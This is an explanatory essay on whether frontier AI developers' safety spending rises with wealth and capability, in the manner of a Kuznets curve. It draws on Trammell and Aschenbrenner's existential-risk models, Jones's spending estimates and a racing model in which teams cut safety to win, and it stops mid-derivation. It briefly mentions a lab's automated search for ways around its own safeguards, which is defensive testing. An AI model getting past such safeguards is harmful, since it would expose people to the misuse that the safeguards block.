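# Does safety investment rise with capability and wealth in frontier AI development?

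## What a Kuznets curve for AI safety would look like

The environmental Kuznets curve is the hypothesis that as a country grows richer, pollution first rises and then falls once income per person passes some level, forming an upside-down U on a graph. Some economists expect the risk of catastrophe from advanced technology to follow the same path, because people who already live well give up less when they spend on safety and have more to lose from a catastrophe. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems are a natural place to look for such a curve, since their wealth and the power of their systems have both grown very quickly.

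### From incomes to pollution to catastrophe

The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who asked in *Economic Growth and Income Inequality* (1955) whether income inequality rises or falls as a country develops. His figures for the United States, England and Germany suggested that it falls, most clearly after the 1920s. The top 5 percent of American families received 31 percent of family income in 1929 and 20 percent in the years after the Second World War. This puzzled him because the rich did nearly all the saving and people were moving from the countryside to cities, where incomes were more unequal, and both should have increased inequality. He conjectured a "long swing", in which inequality rises early in industrialisation, levels off, and later falls. He attributed the fall partly to the growing political power of poorer city dwellers and the protective laws that came with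 it. He had almost no data for the early rise, and he called the paper "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation". Deininger and Squire, in *New Ways of Looking at Old Issues*, later found little support for the curve in data that followed countries over time.

In 1991, Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger found the same shape in air pollution while studying the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose critics feared that economic growth would damage Mexico's environment. *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years* (Stern, 2015) recounts that they compared pollution in cities around the world with national income and found that several pollutants peaked at about the income Mexico had then reached, so further growth ought to clean its air. The World Bank popularised the argument in 1992. According to *Confronting the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Dasgupta, Laplante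 and colleagues, 2002), people in a newly industrialising country care more about jobs than clean air, their communities cannot afford abatement (spending that reduces the harm done per unit of output), and regulation is weak. This changes as incomes rise. Economists still dispute how many pollutants follow this pattern.

Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the Kuznets curve to catastrophic risk in a 2020 draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*. In the later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a planner who weighs consumption against survival, and they trace the hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time. At first the planner adopts every dangerous technology as it arrives, and the hazard rate rises. Later the planner gives up a growing share of possible consumption for safety, and the hazard rate falls. "Safety is a luxury", they write, but they warn that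 the result assumes optimal policy.

According to Stern, Kenneth Arrow and colleagues objected in 1995 that growing first and cleaning up later works only if the damage along the way is neither irreversible nor severe enough to stop growth. A country can survive its smoggiest decade and then clean its air, but if extinction happened before AI risk began to fall, no one would be left to reduce it.

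### The hypothesis for AI companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Under the Kuznets hypothesis, as such a company gets richer and its models more capable, the risk from those models first rises and then falls. It rises at first because the company puts little effort into safety while the danger grows. It falls once the company passes some level of wealth or capability, the turning point, after which its safety effort grows faster than the danger. It is a much weaker claim that rich companies spend more on safety than poor ones, and this is almost bound to be true, since a company with fifty times the money spends more on nearly everything.

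Few companies develop frontier AI. In the United States they are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 and which makes Claude; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. In China the leading developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and many of their models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. OpenAI and Anthropic have no business other than AI. Google, Meta and Alibaba have long had large businesses in advertising or online retail, so it is hard to tell from their accounts what AI earns or costs them.

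### Level, share and adequacy

"Safety effort" can mean three things. The safety level is the amount of money, computing power or staff time that a company devotes to safety. The safety share is that amount divided by a stated total, such as all research computing power or all employees. Adequacy is whether the effort keeps pace with the risk from more capable systems.

Consider a hypothetical company whose revenue grows from 1 to 10 units while its safety spending grows from 0.1 to 0.5. Its safety level has risen fivefold, but its safety share, measured against revenue, has halved from 10 percent to 5. The company could accurately cite the first change and a critic the second, but neither shows whether the spending is adequate. That depends on how much safety work the models now require, which does not appear in the company's accounts. If 0.1 was just enough at the start and the newer models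 need 0.3, the company has more than kept up, even though its share fell. If they need 2, it is doing a quarter of what it should, and restoring the 10 percent share would only bring it to half.

The hypothesis is about adequacy, since risk falls only when safety effort grows faster than the danger. But companies can much more easily disclose the level of safety effort or its share of the total, so most of the evidence takes those forms. The share is the better guide to a company's priorities, provided someone states the total. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of public measures that includes how a laboratory divides its compute. Safety's share of a company's compute could follow a different trend from its share of staff.

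The measured safety share also depends heavily on which research is counted and how it is classified. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an online analysis, used a language model to sort companies' published research into safety, capabilities and other, based on the titles. Readers objected that the labs leave most of their capabilities work on language models unpublished, which makes the safety share look too high. They also objected that the count had missed safety posts on a separate Anthropic blog, which makes the share look too low.

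Spending figures also leave out part of the cost of safety. A company that holds back a finished model for two months of testing loses sales, but that loss doesn't appear in any budget. Trammell and Aschenbrenner count this kind of forgone consumption as part of the cost of safety to society. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that, as of 2020, about $100 million a year was spent specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this estimate is probably far too low, partly because it omits forgone consumption.

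### Wealth and capability

The horizontal axis of the pollution curve is income per person. For an AI company, it could be wealth or capability. Wealth can mean revenue (a year's sales), cash (what the company can spend now, including investors' money) or valuation (what investors think the whole company is worth). These measures can differ widely. For example, a company may have an enormous valuation, heavy losses and enough cash for eighteen months. Capability is usually measured with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's models and finances in its overview *Leading AI companies*, publishes one such index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

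The choice between wealth and capability as the axis affects the argument, because wealth makes people willing to pay for safety, while capability creates the danger. The philosopher David Thorstad criticized Aschenbrenner's 2020 model on this point, according to *Summary: High risk, low reward*. He objected that the model made consumption the source of risk, whereas the growth of technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Without the link to consumption, he argued, there is no strong reason to expect wealth to reduce those risks. In the 2024 version, technology itself raises the hazard rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism.

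Capability and wealth are hard to separate at AI companies because better models bring in customers and investors, whose money buys the chips to train still better models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. If such a company also spent more on safety over those years, its safety spending would follow the same rising line whether the company could simply afford more, its staff had begun to worry about the models, or laws and public opinion had changed.

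Companies that are high in capability but low in wealth, or the reverse, offer the best chance of separating the effects of the two. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Yet GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capabilities, scores as high as the best closed models did only six or seven months earlier. If wealth drives safety effort, developers like these should do markedly less than American companies did at the same capability, but if the danger of more capable models drives it, they should do about as much. The comparison is rough because Chinese developers also operate under different laws and disclose different information.

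Comparing companies at one date also may not show how any one company will change as it grows, a problem familiar from research on pollution. Deacon and Norman (2004), in *Is the environmental Kuznets curve an empirical regularity?*, pointed out that support for the pollution curve came mainly from differences between countries. Economists were using comparisons of rich and poor countries to predict what a poor country would do as it grew. When Deacon and Norman (2006), in *Does the Environmental Kuznets Curve Describe How Individual Countries Behave?*, followed countries individually, smoke and particulates fitted the curve no more often than expected by chance. Sulphur dioxide fitted the curve better among the wealthier countries, but a simpler hypothesis also fitted those data.

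If the richest AI developer turns out to be the most careful, its wealth may have had nothing to do with it, because its founders may have cared about safety from the beginning. Following one company from year to year holds the founders more or less constant but doesn't control for other changes over those years. The standard pollution regression, as Stern describes it, handles both problems by including one term for each country's lasting characteristics and another for whatever affected all countries in a given year. This method needs data from many countries over many years. With only about ten companies and a short run of patchy disclosures, nobody can do the same for AI with much confidence.

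### What counts as safety work

Alignment research tries to make models pursue what their developers and users intend. Interpretability research studies how a model works internally. Dangerous-capability tests check whether a model could, for instance, help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Misuse safeguards stop users from getting that help. Anthropic, for example, runs classifiers, or automatic filters, against chemical and biological weapons requests. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that by October 2026 the company had built an automated system to search for ways around its safeguards. Security keeps thieves from copying the model. Some work is harder to classify. Anthropic has a societal impacts team that explores how people use AI in the real world, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as safety work.

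Alignment training is harder to classify as safety spending because it both improves the product and reduces the danger. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and so do people who fear losing control of one. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a single team that trains Claude to be "helpful, harmless, and honest" and also develops the persona of the assistant that customers talk to. Anthropic also maintains that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier systems. If that is right, part of the cost of building a frontier model is arguably a cost of safety research, and the safety share depends heavily on how much of that cost is counted.

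In pollution, a close parallel, Stern separates efficiency gains, where a producer uses less of a polluting input per unit of output, from process changes that cut emissions per unit of input. A factory owner will invest in burning less coal to save money, and cleaner air is a side effect. A chimney filter earns the owner nothing, so it is much better evidence that someone was willing to pay for clean air. AI safety work can be judged similarly, by asking whether the company would have done it anyway to sell the product. By that test, a bioweapons evaluation counts almost entirely as safety investment, security counts partly, since any company guards its trade secrets, and training a model to follow instructions hardly counts.

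This strict count is suited to judging whether wealth makes companies more willing to pay for safety. It shouldn't be used to judge whether safety spending is adequate, because making AI systems obedient lowers the risk even when a company does it for commercial reasons. Trammell and Aschenbrenner face a similar problem with Ord's figure, since many efforts to prevent a catastrophe also aim at smaller harms, and counting only the money spent on existential safety gives too low a total.

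### What would confirm or refute the hypothesis

A rising safety level would not confirm the curve, as the invented company shows, and a falling share alone would not refute it. It would also settle little if risk had not yet started to fall, because a defender of the curve can easily put the turning point in the future. For example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an illustrative simulation in which the hazard rate begins to fall around 2049 if the first year stands for 1949, though they chose some of the numbers for clarity. A fair test therefore has to use signs that should appear on the way to the peak or soon after it.

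If the hypothesis held, individual companies would devote a rising share of their compute and staff to safety over several years, on the strict count, and the increases would follow gains in wealth, not only scandals or new laws. Richer developers would do more than poorer ones had done at a similar capability. Most important, safeguards would be ready before the models that need them, more reliably each year, and serious incidents would become rarer relative to how powerful the models are and how much people use them. Without these last two changes, the others would show only that companies were trying harder.

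It would be strong evidence against the hypothesis if, on more than one measure, the share of resources that several companies devoted to safety stayed flat or fell as they became much richer, while safeguards came later or companies loosened their own rules as models grew more dangerous. It would also be evidence against it if poor developers took as much care as rich ones at the same capability, since wealth would then not explain how much care developers take.

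Some outcomes would be harder to interpret. Kuznets attributed part of the narrowing in incomes to protective laws. If AI companies spend more on safety because governments make them, there may well be a curve for society as a whole, but it would not show that a rich company chooses safety on its own. Risk could also fall without anyone becoming more willing to pay for safety. A newer version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) lists technological solutions as a route to lower risk separate from the Kuznets curve. A cheap and reliable way to make models safe would reduce the danger at rich and poor companies alike, and the safety share might shrink at the same time.

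## Why growing wealth could raise spending on safety

Economists have worked out two main ways growth could first increase a danger and then reduce it. People may want more safety as they get richer, or safety may become cheaper to produce on a large scale. In most of this work, economists study what a planner would do if they controlled a whole economy and wanted the best for its people. They don't predict what any government or company will do.

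### Why richer people should pay more to stay alive

An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, who may need it for food. An extra year of life loses much less of its value, because a richer person can live that year more comfortably. As people get richer, they therefore become willing to give up more consumption for safety, which economists call the wealth effect. This is enough to make them spend more dollars on safety. Whether they should also spend a larger share of their income depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as they consume more.

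Hall and Jones (2007), in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, write the utility of a year in which someone consumes an amount c as

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Death has a utility of zero, and b reflects how good it is to be alive at all. Gamma (γ) is the percentage by which the utility of one more dollar falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. At γ = 1, the formula becomes b plus the logarithm of c.

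To express the value of a year of life in money, divide its utility by the utility of one more dollar, which is c^(−γ). Dividing again by c gives the value of the year as a multiple of a year's consumption:

v(c) = b·c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

If γ is greater than 1, this multiple rises with consumption. Take γ = 2 and b = 5, so that v = 5c − 1. When c is 1, a year of life is worth 4 years of consumption. When c doubles to 2, it is worth 9, and when c doubles again, it is worth 19. With logarithmic utility and the same starting multiple of 4, the two doublings raise the multiple only to 4.7 and then 5.4. If γ is less than 1 and b is zero, the multiple doesn't rise.

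Now suppose a person divides their income between consumption c and health spending h, which lengthens their life. They want to maximise the number of years they live times the utility of each year. At the best division, moving one more dollar from consumption to health adds exactly as much as it takes away, and this condition simplifies to

h/c = η·v(c)

where η (eta) is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1 percent. If η stays at 0.05, the example above gives these results:

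| Consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Health spending | Total income | Health share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 17% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 31% |
| 4 | 19 | 3.8 | 7.8 | 49% |

Hall and Jones used a fuller version of this model to explain why Americans spent 5.2 percent of their resources on health in 1950 and 15.4 percent in 2000. They projected that the best share would probably exceed 30 percent by the middle of this century. They argued against the usual explanation, that medicine had invented expensive new treatments, on the grounds that nobody has to use a treatment just because it exists and that health shares had risen in nearly every advanced country despite very different health systems. They also pointed out that the result depends on η. If nobody could live past 100 whatever they spent, health spending would stop rising at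 that point. Similarly, however rich people become, they have no reason to put more money into AI safety research that doesn't make anyone safer.

*Life and Growth* (Jones 2013, final version 2016) applied this reasoning to dangerous research. In its "Russian roulette" model, research usually raises consumption by some percentage but occasionally kills the person who benefits from it. The acceptable chance of death is roughly the percentage gain divided by v. For a 2 percent gain in consumption, the people in the table would accept a risk of about 0.5 percent when c is 1, 0.2 percent when c is 2 and 0.1 percent when c is 4. If γ is 1 or more, they eventually become rich enough to stop doing research altogether.

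The condition for a rising safety share became stricter when Jones accounted for research that can also save lives. As medicine and safety equipment improve, fewer deaths remain to prevent, so the value of each life has to rise faster than the number of preventable deaths falls. This requires γ to exceed 1 plus the percentage by which mortality falls when life-saving spending rises by 1 percent. Jones estimated that percentage at between 0.1 and 0.3, so γ has to be above about 1.3. If γ is lower, the best safety share shrinks over time even as life gets safer.

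The evidence on γ is mixed. According to Jones, research on asset prices and labour supply often gives values above 1.5, though a few studies of how people shift consumption over time suggest a value below 1. Studies that compare the value of life across samples find that it rises more slowly than income. Two studies that followed the value of life over time found it rising about twice as fast as income, which suggests that γ is around 2. The studies over time are closer to what the Kuznets hypothesis requires, but there are only two of them. Jones also found that health's share of American research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, but he acknowledged that researchers might just have followed the growth in health spending.

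*Are There Limits to Growth?* (Stokey, 1998) had already used the wealth effect to explain the pollution curve. In Stokey's model, a poor country uses the most productive methods available, however dirty, and its pollution grows with its output. Past a certain income, cleaner but less productive methods become worthwhile, and pollution falls if the value of extra consumption declines fast enough. This explanation implies that a country gives up a larger share of its output for clean air as it grows. Brock and Taylor (2010), in *The Green Solow model*, objected that American spending on abatement had stayed a small share of the economy, with little upward trend. They attributed much of the improvement in air quality to technological progress in abatement.

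### When safety gets cheaper on a large scale

Pollution can also fall without any rise in the share of income that people spend on reducing it. Andreoni and Levinson (2001), in *The simple analytics of the environmental Kuznets curve*, showed this with a single person who has an income M and spends it on consumption C and abatement E. Each unit of consumption creates one unit of pollution, and abatement removes C times E units, so the pollution left over is P = C − C·E. The person likes consumption and dislikes pollution equally, so their utility is C − P, which equals C·E. To make this product as large as possible, they spend half of their income on each. Pollution is then

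P = M/2 − M²/4

Pollution rises until M = 1, where it peaks at a quarter of a unit, then falls to zero at M = 2. The share of income spent on abatement stays at 50 percent throughout, so tracking that share alone would not reveal the change in pollution.

The curve comes from increasing returns. Doubling both consumption and abatement doubles the pollution created but quadruples the amount removed. Similarly, a factory's filter might cost nearly the same whether it cleans a little smoke or a lot. The result doesn't require a government or pollution that harms other people, since the person in the example suffers from all of their own.

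*A note on 'the simple analytics of the Environmental Kuznets Curve'* (2006) corrected the general claim. Returns in abatement must not only be increasing but also exceed the returns in creating pollution, because pollution may also grow faster than consumption. Some AI safeguards plausibly have increasing returns, because a company can develop a test or a filter once and use it on every copy of a model. But a model with twice the capability might be far more than twice as dangerous, and in that case the danger could still grow faster than the protection these safeguards provide.

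### A model of extinction

Aschenbrenner (2020) brought together the wealth effect and the danger of technology in a model of existential risk. The version in Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft has two kinds of goods, those that people consume and those that keep them safe, such as laboratory protections and locks on nuclear weapons. With C for total consumption and H for the total amount of safety goods, the hazard rate is

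δ = δ̄·C^ε·H^(−β)

where δ̄ is a constant, ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk and β how strongly safety goods lower it. Everything depends on which of the two is larger. If ε is 1 and β is 0.8, an economy that doubles its output of both kinds of goods becomes about 15 percent more dangerous, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Spending a constant share on safety would then lead to disaster. If β is larger than ε, the same constant share brings the risk down towards zero. When ε is moderately larger, the wealth effect can still produce a rise and then a fall in the hazard rate, because a richer society shifts workers and scientists into safety. But if ε is much larger and research gets harder quickly, no allocation can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

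The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner is simpler. Technology, A, sets the most that people could consume, and it grows at a steady rate g. At each moment the planner chooses the fraction x that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning a risky way of producing something, for instance, or by paying for systems that detect pandemics. The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

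Because α is positive, better technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. But β is larger than α, so the planner can always reduce the danger by holding consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Because β is also above 1, each further sacrifice of consumption reduces the risk by less than the one before.

The planner compares the enjoyment lost by consuming slightly less with the reduction in risk, multiplied by the value of civilisation's whole future. The planner needn't be especially far-sighted, since the curve appears at any ordinary discount rate. While people are poor, consumption is precious and the future isn't worth enough to justify a sacrifice, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rate grows at α·g. Eventually the planner starts to cut x. If γ is above 1, the hazard rate then falls, in the long run at the rate

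g·(β−α)(γ−1) / (β+γ−1)

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with g = 2 percent, γ = 1.5, α = 1 and β = 2. While the hazard rate is rising, it grows by 2 percent a year and doubles in 35 years. Once it is falling, it declines by only 0.4 percent a year in the long run, so halving it takes more than 170 years. Consumption grows by 0.8 percent a year in the long run, although technology would allow 2 percent, and the share of potential consumption that people give up for safety approaches 100 percent. If the present hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year, civilisation's chance of surviving from now on is about 65 percent in this example.

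In this version, the planner spends nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call potentially unappealing. A small change fixes this by assuming that the first units of safety spending are extremely effective, so the planner spends on safety from the start, even as the hazard rate rises. Safety's share of spending can therefore grow from year to year while the hazard rate is still well short of its peak.

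The planner can also fail to prevent a catastrophe. If γ is 1, the hazard rate falls towards zero, but so slowly that the risks of successive years still add up without limit. If γ is below 1, the hazard rate settles at a positive level, and a catastrophe is certain eventually. If β is no larger than α, the planner can contain the danger only by letting consumption shrink to nothing, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation. Slow growth can also rule out long-term survival. If technology grew only as a power of time, then with the values above it would have to grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of surviving indefinitely.

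### The case for faster growth

The model supports speeding up technological development. If the hazard rate depends on the current level of technology, civilisation has to pass through every dangerous level on its way to a safe one, and it faces less total risk if it spends less time at each. If technology instead stagnated at a constant hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving would be about 37 percent over 1,000 years and less than 1 percent over 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that jumping ahead by ten years now would raise the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A planner who expects faster growth also has a more valuable future to protect, which justifies more caution today.

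Faster growth makes people safer only if safety progress speeds up too. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety tools improve on a fixed schedule, however fast dangerous technologies arrive. Humanity then has some chance of survival if growth is slow enough, but none if it is faster. AI could be such a case. *Book Review*, an online review of Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper, recounts an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that building unsafe general AI is easier to divide among many people than building safe general AI, and benefits more from extra computing power. If he is right, extra money and chips would speed up work on unsafe AI more than work on safe AI.

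The recommendation also weakens if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. A laboratory might accidentally create something lethal the first time it runs an experiment, and be fairly safe afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk. The safest course is then to develop nothing new. Whether faster growth helps depends on whether running experiments at the same time is more dangerous than running them one after another, and on whether one safety measure can cover them all. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against accidents at every laboratory in the area, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

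In their December 2025 revision, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and could easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk. This conclusion is more careful than claiming that faster growth is always safer, because it allows that growth can be too fast.

### Objections to the model

Some critics doubt that a smooth hazard rate can describe these dangers. A commenter on *Book Review* objected that existential risks are specific events without precedents, and that safety isn't a commodity that can be produced to offset danger elsewhere. The review also argues that ε and β are not really constants, since the risk depends on the order in which technologies arrive and on how well institutions hold up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove more general versions of their results that don't rely on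 one particular formula. This answers the worry about the exact formula, but the general versions still assume that giving up consumption reliably lowers the hazard rate, so Thorstad's objection to tying risk to consumption, which *Summary* reports, still has some force.

A participant in an online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, raised another objection, suggesting that the case for faster growth probably fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI. The participant preferred to spend a larger fraction of resources on safety without changing growth. Within the model, a high peak is a reason to get past it quickly, as long as everyone must cross it eventually. This is less clear for people alive today, because faster growth brings the worst years into their lifetimes. Targeted safety spending is also compatible with the model.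 Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour measures that reduce risk without holding back technology in general, and they say their results are no argument against regulating dangerous uses.

In a separate discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who worry about AI think in terms of 20 to 100 years. This is a serious problem for applying the curve to AI companies, because a wealth effect that takes a century to work would be little use against a danger that arrives in a decade.

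### How much should be spent on AI risk?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considered a technology that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and asked how large a risk people should accept. The answer depends heavily on γ. In slides summarising the results, Jones (2025) reports that people with logarithmic utility (γ = 1) should accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. With γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk drops to 2 percent or less, because people who already live well gain little from being richer still. But if AI also cured enough diseases to halve mortality, even people with γ = 3 should accept a risk of about 25 percent, because dying of cancer is as bad for them as being killed by AI. Valuing life highly can therefore justify building a dangerous technology as well as being careful with it.

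Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion about AI that could do all economically valuable work better than people. With realistic risk aversion, the planner in their model would often prefer not to build it unless the risk of extinction could be eliminated. This changes only if the enjoyment from greater wealth has no upper limit, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

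Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much safety is worth. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual gross domestic product (GDP) of $85,000 per person. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, this comes to 5 to 10 percent of income each year. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent.

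These calculations assume that the spending would eliminate the risk. For spending that only reduces it, Jones shows that the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers: the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, the risk that remains, and the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. Cautious guesses of 0.01, 1 percent and 180 give a ratio of 1.8 percent.

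His full model starts from a 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years if nobody spends anything to reduce it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He sets γ at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would still leave a risk of 0.67 percent. The table shows how the answer changes when he alters one assumption at a time.

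| Changed assumption | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

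The optimal share to spend on safety falls from 15.8 percent in the baseline to 12.5 percent if safety spending is much more effective, because less money is enough. The share also falls if spending is much less effective, because the money achieves so little. A low safety share could therefore reflect neglect, very effective safety methods or very ineffective ones.

Because nobody knows the right values for the model, Jones ran it 10 million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including initial risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent of them. Spending nothing is best when the risk is tiny or the money hardly reduces it. For example, the best share would be zero if spending were a fifth as effective as in his baseline. When he allowed initial risks of up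 to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on guesses about how well safety spending works, which nobody has measured, but most of them are very large. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### From a planner to the people who decide

What a planner would choose can be far from what people do. If Jones is right that the best amount of spending on safety is far above what anyone spends, then the wealth effect has not yet led people to behave as his model recommends. Hall and Jones set aside the insurance schemes and other institutions that determine what Americans actually spend on health. Jones writes that AI laboratories don't bear the huge costs they impose on other people, and that the result without intervention is almost certainly inefficient.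 He also sees a prisoner's dilemma among the laboratories, in which each prefers to race whatever the others do.

According to *Book Review*, the main criticism of Aschenbrenner's paper from Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, was that the world doesn't make decisions as a planner does. If it did, he argued, it would have prepared properly for a new coronavirus after the SARS outbreak, and it would already spend far more on the technical safety of AI. He thought that solving problems of conflict and bargaining would reduce the risk more than changing the speed of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely agree that the world doesn't decide this way. Their result about growth holds only to the extent that governments do, or eventually will, balance consumption against safety correctly, and they call for more research on what happens when governments don't.

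The wealth that counts in these models is the consumption of everyone who might die. In the 2024 model, a single quantity, A, sets both how rich people could be and how dangerous their technology is, but with AI, wealth and danger may grow at different rates. At 2 percent growth a year, a household's consumption rises by about 6 percent in three years. Over roughly that time, by Epoch AI's estimates, Anthropic's annual rate of spending on computing grew about ninetyfold. If danger grows as fast as the companies do, while the public's willingness to pay for safety grows only as fast as household incomes, the wealth effect will come too late, unless AI makes ordinary people much richer first.

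## Why a competing company may not follow that logic

The planner's safety share rises with wealth because extra consumption matters less to people who already live well. But another billion dollars of profit is worth about as much to shareholders when the company is huge as when it is small, because each of them gets only a small part of it. A company also counts only the losses that fall on itself, and rivals may overtake it while it is being careful.

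### What a company would spend to protect itself

Suppose that a company which spends s billion dollars on safety has an accident with probability

p = p0·e^(−ks)

Here p0 is the probability if it spends nothing, and k measures how quickly spending reduces the risk. If k is 1 per billion dollars, each extra billion removes about 63 percent of whatever risk is left. An accident costs the company L. The company wants the lowest possible total of safety spending and expected losses, s + p·L, so it keeps spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected losses. The solution, using the natural logarithm, is

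s = ln(k·p0·L) / k

If k·p0·L is less than 1, even the first dollar isn't worth spending, and s is zero.

Suppose p0 is 0.1 and an accident would destroy the company, so that L is the company's entire value. A company worth $100 billion then spends $2.3 billion on safety, and one worth $1,000 billion spends $4.6 billion. The safety level doubles and the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, but the safety share, measured against the company's value, falls from 2.3 to 0.46 percent. Each company stops spending when its expected loss reaches $1 billion, and the larger company must reduce its risk to a tenth of the smaller one's to reach that point.

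So the share spent on safety can fall while the company becomes safer, but this depends on safety spending being extremely effective. If spending reduces risk less, as in the formula p = p0/(1 + s), the share still falls, from 2.2 to 0.9 percent, but the risk falls only from 3.2 to 1 percent.

More capable models could change the answer by being more dangerous to begin with, which raises p0, or harder to make safe, which lowers k. The table uses the first formula.

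| Company | p0 | k | Loss it counts | Safety spending | Share of its value | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $100 billion | 10% | 1 | $100 billion | $2.3 billion | 2.3% | 1% |
| Worth $1,000 billion | 10% | 1 | $1,000 billion | $4.6 billion | 0.46% | 0.1% |
| Same, models more dangerous | 50% | 1 | $1,000 billion | $6.2 billion | 0.62% | 0.1% |
| Same, safety 10 times harder | 10% | 0.1 | $1,000 billion | $23 billion | 2.3% | 1% |
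| Same, safety 100 times harder | 10% | 0.01 | $1,000 billion | nothing | 0% | 10% |
| Same, but pays for a million deaths | 10% | 1 | $11,000 billion | $7.0 billion | 0.70% | 0.009% |

When p0 rises, the company increases its safety spending just enough to cancel the increase, so the remaining risk stays the same. When safety becomes ten times harder, the company spends five times as much and still ends up with ten times the risk. If safety becomes a hundred times harder, the company spends nothing on it.

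The last row adds an externality, which is harm to people other than the decision-maker. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, an accident that killed a million people would cost the public $10 trillion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company's $1 trillion value, so they ignore most of the damage. If the company had to pay for all of it, it would spend another $2.4 billion on safety, and the public's expected loss would drop from $10 billion to about $0.9 billion.

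A richer company has more of its own to lose, so for a disaster of fixed size, its private losses get closer to the public's as it grows. This is probably the best argument for expecting a company to become more careful with wealth. But for extinction, the public's losses would still far exceed the company's. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans come to $3,400 trillion, hundreds of times what any company is worth.

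A company may also escape part of its own share of the damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. L in the formula is then smaller than the company's value, even if the harm is enormous.

### What a lead is worth

Safety work takes time as well as money, and in a race, a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

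*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and very simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s finishes first, so a team can catch up by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

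Suppose that the teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its AI would then work with about that probability. If it accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can afford without being overtaken is

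s = Δ/e

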